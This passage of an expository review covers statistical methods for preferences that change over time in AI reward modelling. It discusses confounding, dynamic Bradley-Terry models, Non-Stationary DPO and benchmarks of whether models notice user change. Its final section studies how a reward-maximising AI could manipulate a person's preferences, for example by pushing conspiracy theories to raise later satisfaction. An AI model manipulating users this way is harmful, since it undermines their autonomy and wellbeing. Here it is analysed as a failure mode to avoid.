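Products like this can vary widely between raters. Suppose each rater has an 80% chance of making one choice and a 20% chance of making the other in each of 20 waves. A rater who made the less likely choice three times would count 64 times as much as one who never did. Stabilised weights reduce the spread by replacing the 1 in the numerator with the chance of the exposure given earlier exposures alone. In the example, the largest weight falls from 5 to 3.4. Kallus and Santacatterina instead choose weights that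 balance the confounders while penalising extreme values. In their simulations, these weights gave smaller errors than either stabilised or unstabilised weights.

Leyrat, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) explain in *A review and evaluation of standard methods to handle missing data* that analysts can account for dropout in the same framework by multiplying a person's exposure weight by a second weight for remaining in the data. When they simulated studies with some confounder values missing, dropping people with incomplete records biased the estimated effect in almost every scenario. Researchers who measure liking in a panel therefore can't safely discard everyone who skipped the question once.

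### The g-formula

Robins's earlier method, the g-formula, reaches the same answer without weights. For the example, it is

$$E[Y(a_1, a_2)] = \sum_{l} P(L = l \mid a_1)\; E[Y \mid a_1, l, a_2]$$

where $L$ is 1 if the rater likes warmth and 0 otherwise. With use in both months, this is $0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.54$. With use in neither, it is 0.38. Ordinary adjustment holds liking constant when comparing early users with the others. The g-formula instead gives each group the amount of liking that its early exposure produced.

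For a longer panel, analysts predict the confounders at each wave from what came before, set the exposure to the history they want to study, and carry the prediction forward to the outcome. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) proves that this calculation is equivalent to a reinforcement learning method that evaluates a sequence of decisions by working backwards from the end.

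Weighting depends on a good model of who gets which exposure, while the g-formula depends on good models of the confounders and the outcome. Doubly robust methods combine the two and need only one method's models to be right. *Doubly-robust causal inference for multi-valued treatment regimes with recurrent neural networks* (2026) extends this approach to exposures with more than two levels, which would suit studies of an AI whose warmth varies by degree.

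### What has to be true

Both methods rely on three assumptions about the data:

- **Consistency.** The outcome recorded for a rater is the one that their history of exposure would produce. For this to mean anything, the exposure has to be well defined. If "using a warm AI" covers a cheerful assistant and a simulated romantic partner, the estimate is an average over very different things. One rater's exposure also mustn't change another's outcome.
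- **No unmeasured confounding at each wave.** Among raters with the same recorded past, who gets the next exposure has nothing to do with how they would have answered.
- **Positivity.** Every exposure is possible for every kind of rater at every wave. If all the people who like warmth had used the AI again, there would be nobody to give a weight of 5.

Researchers can check positivity in the data, at least roughly, but they can't check whether they have missed a confounder. A sensitivity analysis can show how strong a missing confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. *Sensitivity Analysis for Marginal Structural Models* (Bonvini, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) offers three ways to do this.

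One method assumes that unmeasured confounding could shift the average outcome for any history by at most $\delta$. Suppose people had chosen for themselves whether to use the AI in the first month, and the estimated effect was still 16 points. That estimate is the difference between two averages, and each could be off by up to $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 5 points, the true effect could be anywhere from 6 to 26 points. The true effect could be zero only if $\delta$ were at least 8 points.

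Another approach assumes a limit on how much an unmeasured factor could change someone's chance of the exposure they had. In the example, the estimated effect of later use among early users is zero. If loneliness could raise or lower the chance of each second-month choice by a factor of at most 1.1, the true effect would be within about 6 points of zero. With a factor of 1.5, the limit is 25 points, slightly more than the false effect that the analysis was meant to remove. Results based on moderately large weights can be this sensitive to unmeasured factors.

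The remaining method assumes that unmeasured confounding affects only a certain share of people. That might suit a panel in which most raters take whatever tasks they are given and a few choose their own.

How long the hidden factor lasts also matters. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) calculates bounds for cases where a hidden factor, such as a bad day, affects only one exposure and what immediately follows. Analysts can work out these bounds one stage at a time, starting from the last. They generally can't do this when the hidden factor persists, as chronic loneliness does, because it connects all the stages.

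### Ratings that change what raters see

Training on preference data has this feedback built in, because raters' choices shape the next version of an AI system, and that version's responses may then change what raters like.

An assistant might become warmer for users who choose warm answers, and after six months the users with the warmest assistants might also have the strongest preference for warmth. Comparing them with other users would exaggerate the assistant's effect, because their tastes helped to make it warm. But adjusting for all their earlier ratings would hide any effect the assistant had already had on those ratings. Because the ratings both influence the assistant's later warmth and are influenced by its earlier warmth, as with liking in the earlier example, a marginal structural model is a natural choice.

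Logs have an advantage over most observational data. If software sets the warmth by a rule that uses only recorded ratings, the analyst can calculate the chance of each exposure and doesn't have to guess what influenced it. But the rule must include some randomness, because positivity fails if users with the same history always get the same warmth. A developer could avoid this by setting the warmth at random for a small share of users each month.

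Estimation is harder when all raters share one model, as they usually do. If they all move to a new version on the same day, nobody is left on the old one, and weighting cannot separate the effect of the version from the effect of the date. A developer could instead move teams of raters at different times. *Fixed-Effects Models for Causal Inference in Longitudinal Cluster Randomized and Quasi-Experimental Trials* (2026) shows that fixed-effects models can then remove stable differences between individuals as well as between teams. But if all the teams' labels train the same model, each rater's choices affect what the others see, which violates the consistency assumption. To avoid this, a developer would have to train a separate model for each group and compare the groups.

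### Confounding in preference learning

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) applies the same three assumptions to single labels. It treats the prompt and its two responses as the exposure and the rater's choice as the outcome. Confounding arises when people write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, ask specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and tend to like them. A reward model trained on those labels may learn to reward jargon for everyone.

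The researchers tested the problem on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with one set of prompts judged for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. An augmented version adds synthetic labels so that every pair of responses has a judgement for both objectives. They varied $\rho$, the share of training examples in which the type of prompt matched the rater's objective. At $\rho = 0.5$ prompt type and objective are unrelated, and at $\rho = 1$ they always match, as in the original dataset.

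They then tested whether the reward models could predict what raters with one objective would choose on the other type of prompt. At $\rho = 1$, all three models got just under 55% of these cases right, barely better than guessing, though they did well when the prompt type matched the objective. Accuracy rose as $\rho$ fell. A model that processed the text the same way for both objectives and then scored it separately for each was more accurate than one that took the objective as an extra input. Penalising the model for retaining information that predicted the objective improved accuracy further, especially when confounding was strong.

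The practical advice is to assign prompts at random where possible. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that their experiments supplied each rater's objective, which developers can't usually observe. The objectives also never changed, whereas a real user might start by testing a chatbot's limits and later rely on it for work, partly because of how it answered the first time.

In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) study a related problem, which arises when logged ratings come from people who chose their own AI model. A reader who likes concise summaries may pick a concise model and also rate it more highly, so its average rating partly reflects who uses it. Their method uses a small experiment that assigns models at random to learn how people score different outputs, and reruns each model on stored prompts to see what it would have written. They prove that these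 two sources are enough to estimate each model's value, and that the large log only makes the estimate more precise.

The proof assumes that, given the prompt and the model, nothing else about the user affects the output. Jin and Syrgkanis state that this assumption fails when interactions are repeated or adaptive, which is the case that matters for changing preferences.

*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) also combines a small randomised dataset with a large confounded one, using a doubly robust method to train a language model. Because of the randomised data, the method still worked when its outcome model was trained on completely reversed data, whereas a method that relied on the outcome model alone got significantly worse.

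No published reward-learning study appears to have adjusted for confounders that vary over time. The closest studies either treat the confounder as fixed or cover only a single interaction. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) lists confounding across time as one problem that methods for evaluating AI agents from logs need to handle.

Few outsiders could attempt such a study with existing data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the available datasets usually lack records of raters' workload, their breaks, the content they saw earlier, and how tasks were assigned to them. Suppose distressing content strains raters, and a vendor moves the most strained ones to easier tasks. If strain also affects their choices, it is a time-varying confounder, and weighting can correct for it only if someone recorded it before each new assignment.

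## How can a reward model represent preferences that change?

The standard Bradley–Terry formula has no term for time, so a reward model that uses it blends old preferences with new ones. Keswani and colleagues point out that Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains an AI system on preference labels without a separate reward model, has the same weakness.

The simplest remedy is to let the scores depend on time:

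$$P(A \succ B \mid x, t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,A,t) - r(x,B,t)]}}$$

The dynamic Bradley–Terry model works exactly like the ordinary model on any one date, but lets scores change between dates. Statisticians developed it mainly for sport, where teams get better or worse from season to season.

Fitting it is harder, because one date rarely has enough comparisons. If response A won the only comparison on 1 June, the best-fitting gap for that day is infinite. AI responses add another problem. A football team plays every week, but a response may appear in a single comparison and never again. Maystre, Kristof and Grossglauser (2019), in *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics*, offer a way round this. They write each score as a weighted sum of features and let the weights change:

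$$r(x, A, t) = \phi(x, A) \cdot \theta_t$$

For a reward model, $\phi(x,A)$ could list qualities of the response, such as its length and warmth, and $\theta_t$ could represent how much raters value each quality at time $t$. Labels on responses about wine stains in March and tax forms in April would then both help show whether raters are starting to value brevity more.

### Three ways to use labels from other dates

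State-space models start with an assumption about how the weights change over time. For example, each week's weights might equal last week's plus a small random step. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella, 2023) describes the calculation as two alternating steps. Before new labels arrive, the model makes its estimates less certain, because the weights may have changed. When the labels arrive, it adjusts the estimates to fit them, with larger adjustments if the estimates were uncertain. Chess ratings work in a similar way, and *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) compares Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill as simplified versions of one such method.

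A state-space model can estimate present preferences from the labels so far, which is called filtering. It can also revise its estimates for the spring using labels from the summer, which is called smoothing. A developer about to train an AI system needs filtering, while a researcher studying how preferences changed would use smoothing. Exact calculations are possible only for fairly simple models, so a developer would probably apply a state-space model to a few features or to the last layer of a reward model.

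Kernel smoothing doesn't require a description of how the weights change. To estimate the scores for 1 June, *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Bong, Li and colleagues, 2020) fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry model but gives comparisons less influence the further they are from that date. The bandwidth controls how quickly this influence falls. If it is too wide, the estimate mixes old preferences with new ones, and if it is too narrow, few comparisons are left.

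This flexibility takes a lot of data. When scores never change and comparisons are spread evenly, reducing the error to a tenth of its size takes about 100 times as many comparisons. When scores change, Bong and colleagues' error rate implies about 1,000 times as many. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2023) assumes that scores change more smoothly, and its error rate implies about 320 times as many.

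The third approach, discounting, suits someone who only wants to know current preferences. It multiplies a comparison's weight by a number $\gamma$, below 1, for every unit of time since the comparison was labeled. In the wine-stain item from earlier, 60% of raters chose A in the spring and 86% did in the autumn. With equal weights, A wins 73% of the time and the fitted gap is 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.7 per month and the labels are six months apart, the spring labels get a weight of $0.7^6 = 0.12$. A's weighted share is then 83% and the gap is 1.6, much closer to the autumn gap of 1.8. But if opinion had never changed, this discount would have made 100 labels only as informative as about 62.

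### Non-Stationary DPO

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, applied discounting to language models. Their method, Non-Stationary DPO, works like this:

1. Record the age $a_i$ of each comparison in time steps, with 0 for the newest.
2. Assume that the labels follow a dynamic Bradley–Terry model, so that old labels reflect old preferences.
3. Calculate an implicit reward for each response from the AI system's own probabilities. This is $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of response $y$ under the system in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a fixed reference version, and $\beta$ sets the scale. The full formula has another term, but it is the same for both responses and cancels.
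4. Subtract the rejected response's reward from the preferred response's reward to get a gap $h_i$.
5. Adjust the system to minimise the discounted loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \gamma^{a_i} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-h_i}}$$

The loss is large when the system gives a higher reward to the response that the rater rejected. The factor $\gamma^{a_i}$ makes such mistakes count less on old comparisons. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO. It fits only present preferences and doesn't estimate what people preferred in the past or how they changed. The same discount applies to every rater and every kind of prompt.

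Son and colleagues prove a limit on the method's regret, which is how much less reward the trained system earns, by current preferences, than the best possible one. Let $n$ be the number of comparisons, $d$ the number of features, $N$ the number of time steps, and $\Delta$ a limit on the total distance the true weights travel. If $\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\Delta/(dN)}$, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is at most of the order of

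$$d\,\Delta^{1/2}\, n^{-1/4}$$

Halving the limit takes 16 times as many comparisons. For methods that assume fixed rewards, the limit is proportional to $n^{-1/2}$, so halving it takes four times as many.

The proof requires the system to choose responses by a formula that is linear in known features, which is far simpler than a real language model. The reference version must produce enough variety in every feature, and every time step must have a similar number of comparisons. The developer must also know the limit $\Delta$ in advance, which would take the kind of repeated data that few developers collect.

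The guarantee is also weaker than it looks for preferences that never stop changing. If they drift at a steady rate, $\Delta$ and $n$ both grow in proportion to the time covered, so the limit grows like $n^{1/4}$. It shrinks only if total drift grows more slowly than the square root of the number of comparisons. This makes sense because even a large number of old labels can't show exactly what a changing preference is today.

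### When the learner chooses what to compare

A similar limit applies when an algorithm picks the comparisons itself. In the dueling bandit problem, it chooses two of $m$ options in each of $N$ rounds and sees which one wins. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, measure its total regret against a benchmark that can change from round to round. If preferences switch $J$ times, the regret is of the order of

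$$\sqrt{J m N}$$

When preferences switch abruptly $J$ times over $N$ rounds, with $m$ options to compare, the total regret of Saha and Gupta's algorithm is of the order of $\sqrt{JmN}$. For gradual change, it is of the order of $V^{1/3} m^{1/3} N^{2/3}$, where $V$ adds up the largest change in any pair's win probability from each round to the next. Saha and Gupta prove that no algorithm can do better in either case, apart from logarithmic factors. With abrupt switches, average regret per round is therefore about $\sqrt{Jm/N}$, which goes to zero only if switches become rarer. Their algorithm must be given $J$ to reach this rate. Otherwise, its regret bound grows in proportion to $J$ rather than its square root.

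The algorithm returns a little weight to every option in each round, so an option that has been losing for a long time can recover quickly. Developers could similarly keep collecting some comparisons that include the kinds of answers raters have been rejecting. If they stopped collecting comparisons with long answers because those lost in the spring, they couldn't discover that raters had come to like them by the autumn.

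### How Son and colleagues simulated drift

Son and colleagues' experiments simulated a change in preferences rather than observing one in people. They took existing prompts and responses, assigned each comparison to one of 100 time steps, and used one source of labels for the early steps and another for the late ones.

| Prompts and responses | Early labels | Late labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
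| GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions | Survey answers from the US | Survey answers from Germany, Japan or Brazil | Gradual, over the middle third |
| UltraFeedback | A reward model called PairRM | A reward model called ArmoRM | Sudden, at step 51, 66 or 81 |
| Anthropic's harmlessness data | ArmoRM's helpfulness score | ArmoRM's safety score | Sudden or gradual |

They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on each dataset and measured how often its implicit rewards ranked new pairs as the late source did. On the survey questions, Non-Stationary DPO was right more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. It led by over 10 percentage points when labels moved gradually from helpfulness to safety, and by as much as 20 points after some sudden changes. The lead was largest when the change came late, because most of the labels were then out of date. Adding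 the time step to the prompt in ordinary DPO made little difference.

In a smaller simulation with 2,000 comparisons and eight weights, accuracy stayed above 80% for any $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97. A version that dropped comparisons older than a cut-off eventually did about as well, but was more sensitive to the choice of cut-off.

These results show that discounting works when preferences have changed greatly. On UltraFeedback, it did no better than ordinary DPO unless the two reward models disagreed on more than 70% of the training pairs, far more than the share of answers that people reverse within days. The simulated labels also contain little random error, since a reward model normally gives the same result when it scores the same pair twice.

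For the harmlessness data, Son and colleagues also used the step at which the labels changed to set $\gamma$, so labels from just before the change got a weight of about 1% or less. A developer with real labels wouldn't know when the labels changed, or whether they had changed at all.

Son and colleagues found that Non-Stationary DPO matched ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback labels that didn't change, and they suggest that using it does no harm when it's unclear whether preferences are changing. But they had 10,000 training labels. With 100 labels per step and $\gamma = 0.95$, discounting older labels leaves about as much precision as 3,850 equally weighted labels, which may still have been enough. The lost precision would matter more with fewer or noisier labels.

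### How fast should a model follow new answers?

The right speed depends on how much of the change in people's answers is real. Suppose a rater's liking for brevity takes a random step between waves, and each wave measures it with some error. After every wave, a model updates its estimate:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + K \times (\text{new measurement} - \text{old estimate})$$

If $K$ is 0, the model ignores new answers, and if it is 1, the model forgets old ones. Let $q$ be the variance of the random steps divided by the variance of the errors. To find the best $K$, measure uncertainty in units of the error variance and call the uncertainty after an update $u$. Drift raises it to $u + q$ before the next measurement. The best weight on that measurement is $(u+q)/(u+q+1)$, which is also the uncertainty after the update. Once this settles down, $u$ equals $K$, so

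$$K = \frac{K + q}{K + q + 1}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad K = \frac{-q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4q}}{2}$$

Each new wave then multiplies an earlier measurement's weight by $1 - K$, so $1 - K$ plays the same role as the discount $\gamma$.

| Drift variance ÷ error variance ($q$) | Best weight on a new measurement ($K$) | Matching discount | Precision if preferences never change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Same as averaging 20 measurements |
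| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | Same as averaging 6 measurements |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Same as averaging 2 measurements |

The last column shows how much accuracy a model loses by mistaking error for drift. If a rater's preference never changes, a model with $K$ at 0.62 estimates it little better after a hundred waves than it would by averaging two. If the preference drifts slightly ($q = 0.01$), using 0.62 instead of 0.10 makes the variance of the model's mistakes 4.7 times as large. Tracking too slowly also increases the variance. If $q$ is 1, using 0.10 instead of 0.62 makes it 7.4 times as large.

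Developers therefore have to estimate $q$. Duffield and colleagues warn that a state-space model's estimates of the present can be far off if its assumptions about drift and error are wrong. Repeated measurements help because, as in the three-wave test, a change caused by error tends to reverse at the next wave. Under this model, the correlation between one change and the next is $-1/(2+q)$, which is −0.5 with no drift and −0.33 when $q$ is 1. When $q$ is 0.01, the correlation is −0.498, almost the same as with no drift, so slow drift can be detected only over longer intervals.

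The best updating speed also differs between one person and a population. Suppose everyone's preference drifts together, with a variance of 0.001 per wave, and each person's error variance is 1. For one rater, $q$ is 0.001 and the best weight on the newest labels is 0.03. Averaging 1,000 raters cuts the error variance to 0.001, so $q$ for the average is 1 and the best weight is 0.62. A reward model for a large population can therefore reasonably follow the latest labels while a personal one changes little.

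But a population's labels can also change because a new vendor supplied the raters, or because the old ones have learned the task. A reward model trained with a discount based on age alone will follow those changes too. The discount also gives a recent label chosen at random more weight than an older one that reflects a firm preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the field lacks tools for telling whether a label reflects a stable preference, a weak one or none.

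### A separate speed for each kind of change

A reward model could avoid choosing a single speed by giving each rater several parts that change at different rates. Let $\theta_{it}$ be how much rater $i$ values brevity at time $t$:

$$\theta_{it} = \mu_t + T_i + D_{it} + S_{it}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average for all raters, which may change over time. The other terms are still the rater's trait, drift and state, but now measured from that average.

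The chance of choosing A is then a logistic function of $\theta_{it}$ times the difference in brevity between the two responses. A full model would have a similar equation for each quality that raters care about.

Maystre and colleagues' method can combine parts like these in one score. It describes each part by how strongly its values at two dates are related, then adds the descriptions together. A part can stay constant, wander without limit, or fluctuate around a fixed level. In tests on sports results, the method predicted better than competing methods, and different sports needed different combinations of parts. Maystre and colleagues note that the method could also apply to human preferences.

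$T_i$ is only a starting point if drift wanders, as in the active updating model, but it is a baseline if drift fluctuates around a fixed level, as in the settled dispositions model. The two are hard to tell apart in a short panel, because someone who takes a year to return to their baseline will look, over 13 weeks, like someone who has changed permanently.

Each part needs its own kind of repeated data:

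| Part | What researchers need |
|---|---|
| Random error | Anchor items repeated within a session |
| State | Several similar items in each session, and several sessions |
| Drift | At least three waves, far enough apart for changes to add up |
| Trait | The same raters in every wave, judging many items |
| Shared change | Refreshment samples, to separate it from practice and dropout |

Leaving out the state can make a model change far too quickly. Suppose a rater's drift has a variance of 0.02 per month and their state has a variance of 0.3. A monthly session of 60 close comparisons, each differing by one unit of brevity, measures their preference with an error variance of at least $4/60$, or about 0.07. The state counts as error when estimating the lasting preference, so $q$ is $0.02/0.37$ and the best weight on a new session is 0.21. If a developer counted the state as drift, $q$ would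 be 4.8 and the weight would be 0.85, so one hurried session would largely replace the model's earlier estimate of the rater's preference.

A reward model with separate parts for a rater's lasting and temporary preferences could favour short answers for the rest of a session when the rater is hurried, then mostly return to its old estimate in the next session. Sixty comparisons are too few to show how much one person's preferences drift in a month, but a model can estimate the typical drift from all the raters together and apply it to each.

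*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a reward model that adapts to examples of a person's current preferences instead of staying fixed. It proves that the model can recover the rewards correctly, even for preferences it hasn't encountered, if the examples include response times as well as choices. A single choice of A over B doesn't show how strongly the rater preferred A, but a quick choice often means the preference was strong. It is still unclear how quickly the model should adapt to recent choices, since a few of them may only reflect a bad day.

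### Can AI models notice that a user has changed?

A system that keeps a user's whole history could in principle work out their current preferences from what has happened to them. Li and colleagues built HorizonBench to test this, and describe the task as reward modelling for one user at one moment. They generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. One user likes Socratic discussion at first, but wants direct frameworks after becoming a chief executive, and never says so. When this user later asks a question, the AI model must pick the best of five responses. If a preference has changed, one of the wrong responses fits the old preference.

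Li and colleagues tested 25 models on 4,245 questions. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Such low scores are possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five AI models all got wrong without the history.

If wrong answers were spread evenly, 25% of them would match the outdated preference. All 25 models exceeded this, with an average of 29.2%. They were only slightly less accurate on changed preferences (25.1%) than on unchanged ones (27.9%), so most of their failures had little to do with change.

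The outdated answers were also concentrated in the conversations written by OpenAI's o3, one of three AI models used to write the test. On these, 38.2% of wrong answers matched the old preference. On the other two models' conversations, which contain three-quarters of the questions, the rates were 25.7% and 24.6%, about what would result if wrong answers were spread evenly across the incorrect options. The rate was higher, 47.7%, in a separate test with shorter histories.

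Li and colleagues later gave 200 questions about changed preferences to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon:

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

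Removing all the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so finding the right ones was not the main obstacle. Telling the models how the preference had changed raised scores by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. A paraphrase that never named the new preference worked almost as well, so the models weren't just matching words. But GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong after being told, which suggests it also has trouble applying a preference or recognising which response fits it.

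Search tools didn't help either. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given only the ten messages that a standard keyword search ranked most relevant, its accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2%. The search found the conversation about the life event less often than a random draw would have. A message about becoming a chief executive shares few words with a later question about whether to be respected or liked.

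People can usually make these inferences when they have the right information. Three annotators saw a user's old preference and what the user had said about the event, then chose the new preference from five options. Their majority answer was correct on 86.7% of 60 questions. This shows that the intended answers are reasonable, but not that real people's preferences change in these ways, because an AI model invented both the events and their effects.

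Preference change is also probably more common in HorizonBench than in real life. The preference has changed in 59% of the test's questions, whereas 17.5% of events in the human panel moved several ratings, and even that figure may include a lot of error. An AI model that readily assumed change after every life event, which is the same mistake as setting $K$ too high, could do well on many HorizonBench questions and still be wrong about most real users.

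*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) based a similar test on real behaviour. It started from more than a million records of what people liked, watched or skipped on social media over 30 days, which GPT-5.5 turned into 200 detailed user histories. One task checks whether a response takes into account that a preference has changed or expired. Eight combinations of AI models and memory tools scored between 56.9% and 79.7%. GPT-5.5 did better with a running written summary of the user (79.7%) than with the full history (73.1%), the opposite of the HorizonBench result for notes. A summary can probably capture a change more easily when it shows up in many small actions than when a single event only implies it.

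However, the dataset behind these histories protects privacy by drawing each simulated user's actions from a pool of about ten people with similar interests. Some of the apparent changes could therefore be differences between people.

### No test on a real panel yet

No published study appears to have trained a reward model on raters' judgements of AI responses and tested it on the same raters' judgements in later waves. Son and colleagues simulated preference drift. Li and colleagues used their human panel only to set how often and by how much their simulated users changed. The kidney study comes closest, because it tested models on later sessions, but those models could not represent change.

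A direct test would need the same raters to judge AI responses in perhaps five waves. Researchers could fit several reward models to data from the first four waves and have each predict the fifth. One model would ignore dates, another would use only the fourth wave, a third would discount old labels, and a fourth would have separate parts for trait, drift and state. The fifth wave should include new items as well as anchor items, because a model can score well on anchor items by repeating each rater's earlier answers. If the model that ignores dates predicts best, drift over that period is too small to be worth tracking.

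## Should a reward model follow changing values or hold to stable ones?

Even a reward model that tracked every change in a person's preferences would not determine which preference an AI system should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger, and the assistant can't satisfy both requests.

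The problem is worse if the assistant caused the change. Suppose its developers trained it to keep Alice satisfied, and soothing her worries about her health worked better than nagging. Alice now eats badly and feels fine about it. She approves of what the assistant did, but she would have been horrified by it when she first gave the instruction.

### When the AI can change the reward function

Engineers usually model an AI system's choices as a Markov decision process. The system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a single reward function scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add a variable $\theta$ for the person's cognitive state, which covers the preferences, beliefs and moods that affect how they judge the AI. Each value of $\theta$ has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. The rule for what happens next is

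$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The transition function gives the probability of the next state $s$ and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action $a$. An action can therefore change the standard by which the person will judge later actions.

In their main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it doesn't, he goes back to his natural state. These payoffs come from a second example in the paper with the same mathematics:

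| Who judges | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose developers reward the AI for Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step. Over $H$ steps, doing nothing earns $10H$. Showing him conspiracy theories every time costs 100 at the first step, which the natural Bob judges, and then earns 100 at each of the others:

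$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200$$

With two steps, doing nothing earns more total reward than converting Bob, 20 to 0. Converting him earns more with three steps, 100 to 30, and with twenty, 1,800 to 200. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simple settings in which a person can change once and never change back. If the average long-run reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, the best policy over a long enough period always changes the person, because later gains outweigh any initial objection.

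Developers could measure Bob's preferences at the start and use them throughout, so that the AI leaves the natural Bob alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when they measured his preferences, the AI will show him conspiracy theories for ever, and would even try to win him back if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring again later might not help, since Bob, once locked in, would ask for more conspiracy theories. The danger is relevant to any reward model that developers train once and use for a long time.

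An AI that holds to a person's initial preferences can also change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into poetry. He then hates being a poet, but the AI keeps him at it because his original self would have wanted that.

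### Eight ways to decide whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in which version of the person judges the AI.

| Objective | What it rewards | What the AI does to the natural Bob | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Satisfaction at each step, judged by the person at that step | Converts him, given three steps or more | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
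| Final reward | Every step, judged by the person at the end | Converts him, even with one step | Objections count for nothing once the AI has removed them |
| Initial reward | Every step, judged by the person at the start | Leaves him alone | Can lock in a bad start, or create an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Every step, judged by the person as they would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives no credit for improving on that path, and still creates the poet |
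| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, provided preferences develop as they would have without the AI | Leaves him alone | Rules out good influence as well as bad |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step, judged by the person now | Leaves him alone | Favours clickbait and prevents planning |
| Privileged reward | Every step, judged by one version chosen in advance | Depends on the version | Someone has to choose the version |
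| ParetoUD | Results that every version finds at least as good as inaction, with no further gain possible for one version except at another's expense | Leaves him alone | Inaction may be the only option that qualifies |

Existing training methods loosely resemble several of these objectives. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time is close to real-time reward. Learning a reward model once and then training an AI system against it can amount to initial reward. Standard RLHF resembles final reward because raters judge a response after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone may have already swayed them. It also resembles myopic reward because it scores each response separately. Real preference datasets, however, mix many people in many cognitive states, so the resulting reward model may not represent any actual person at any time.

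ParetoUD, one of the two objectives that Carroll and colleagues propose, does allow some influence. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but all three think that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore lets the AI encourage either career.

### Is none of them good enough?

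Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious. They work out the best policy under each objective in five examples and label it desirable, undesirable or hard to assess. They never label the policies for constrained real-time reward or ParetoUD undesirable, but they object that these two objectives are too cautious. The best policy under constrained real-time reward takes the default action in all five examples, and the best policy under ParetoUD does in four.

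Whether doing nothing is a failure depends on the person's situation. Diana is on the sofa scrolling on her phone and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Her payoffs are the same as Bob's. A rule that uses only payoffs and transitions must treat the two alike, so no such rule can satisfy someone who thinks the AI should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone. This argument is stronger than the comparison of eight objectives because it also covers rules that nobody has thought of yet.

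One reply is that the payoffs leave out relevant differences between the cases. The AI misleads Bob, for example, while Diana knows what exercise does. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description could separate the cases, but doubt that anyone could list every relevant fact for a system as general as a chatbot. Their doubt seems right, but it is no reason to leave out the facts we do know, such as whether the AI lied.

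The examples are also invented, so they show that each objective can fail, but not that it would fail often. They support the view that no single formula will be right everywhere. This is less discouraging than it sounds because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, people manage to help their friends acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

### Following the person as they are now

The argument for following current preferences is that doing so respects the person who has to live with the result. If Alice wants a burger today, an assistant that refuses because of something she said last year gives her past self a parent's authority over her. Developers who override current preferences also need grounds for thinking they know better, and they will sometimes be wrong.

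Bob's case is the standard objection, but it depends on our dislike of conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues give another example that doesn't depend on this dislike. A person initially scores inaction by the AI at 5 and influence at 0. Influence moves them to a second state, where they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. In both states, they would rather the AI did nothing. Yet over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns $0 + 20 + 25 = 45$. Rewarding felt satisfaction can therefore favor influence that the person doesn't want in either state.

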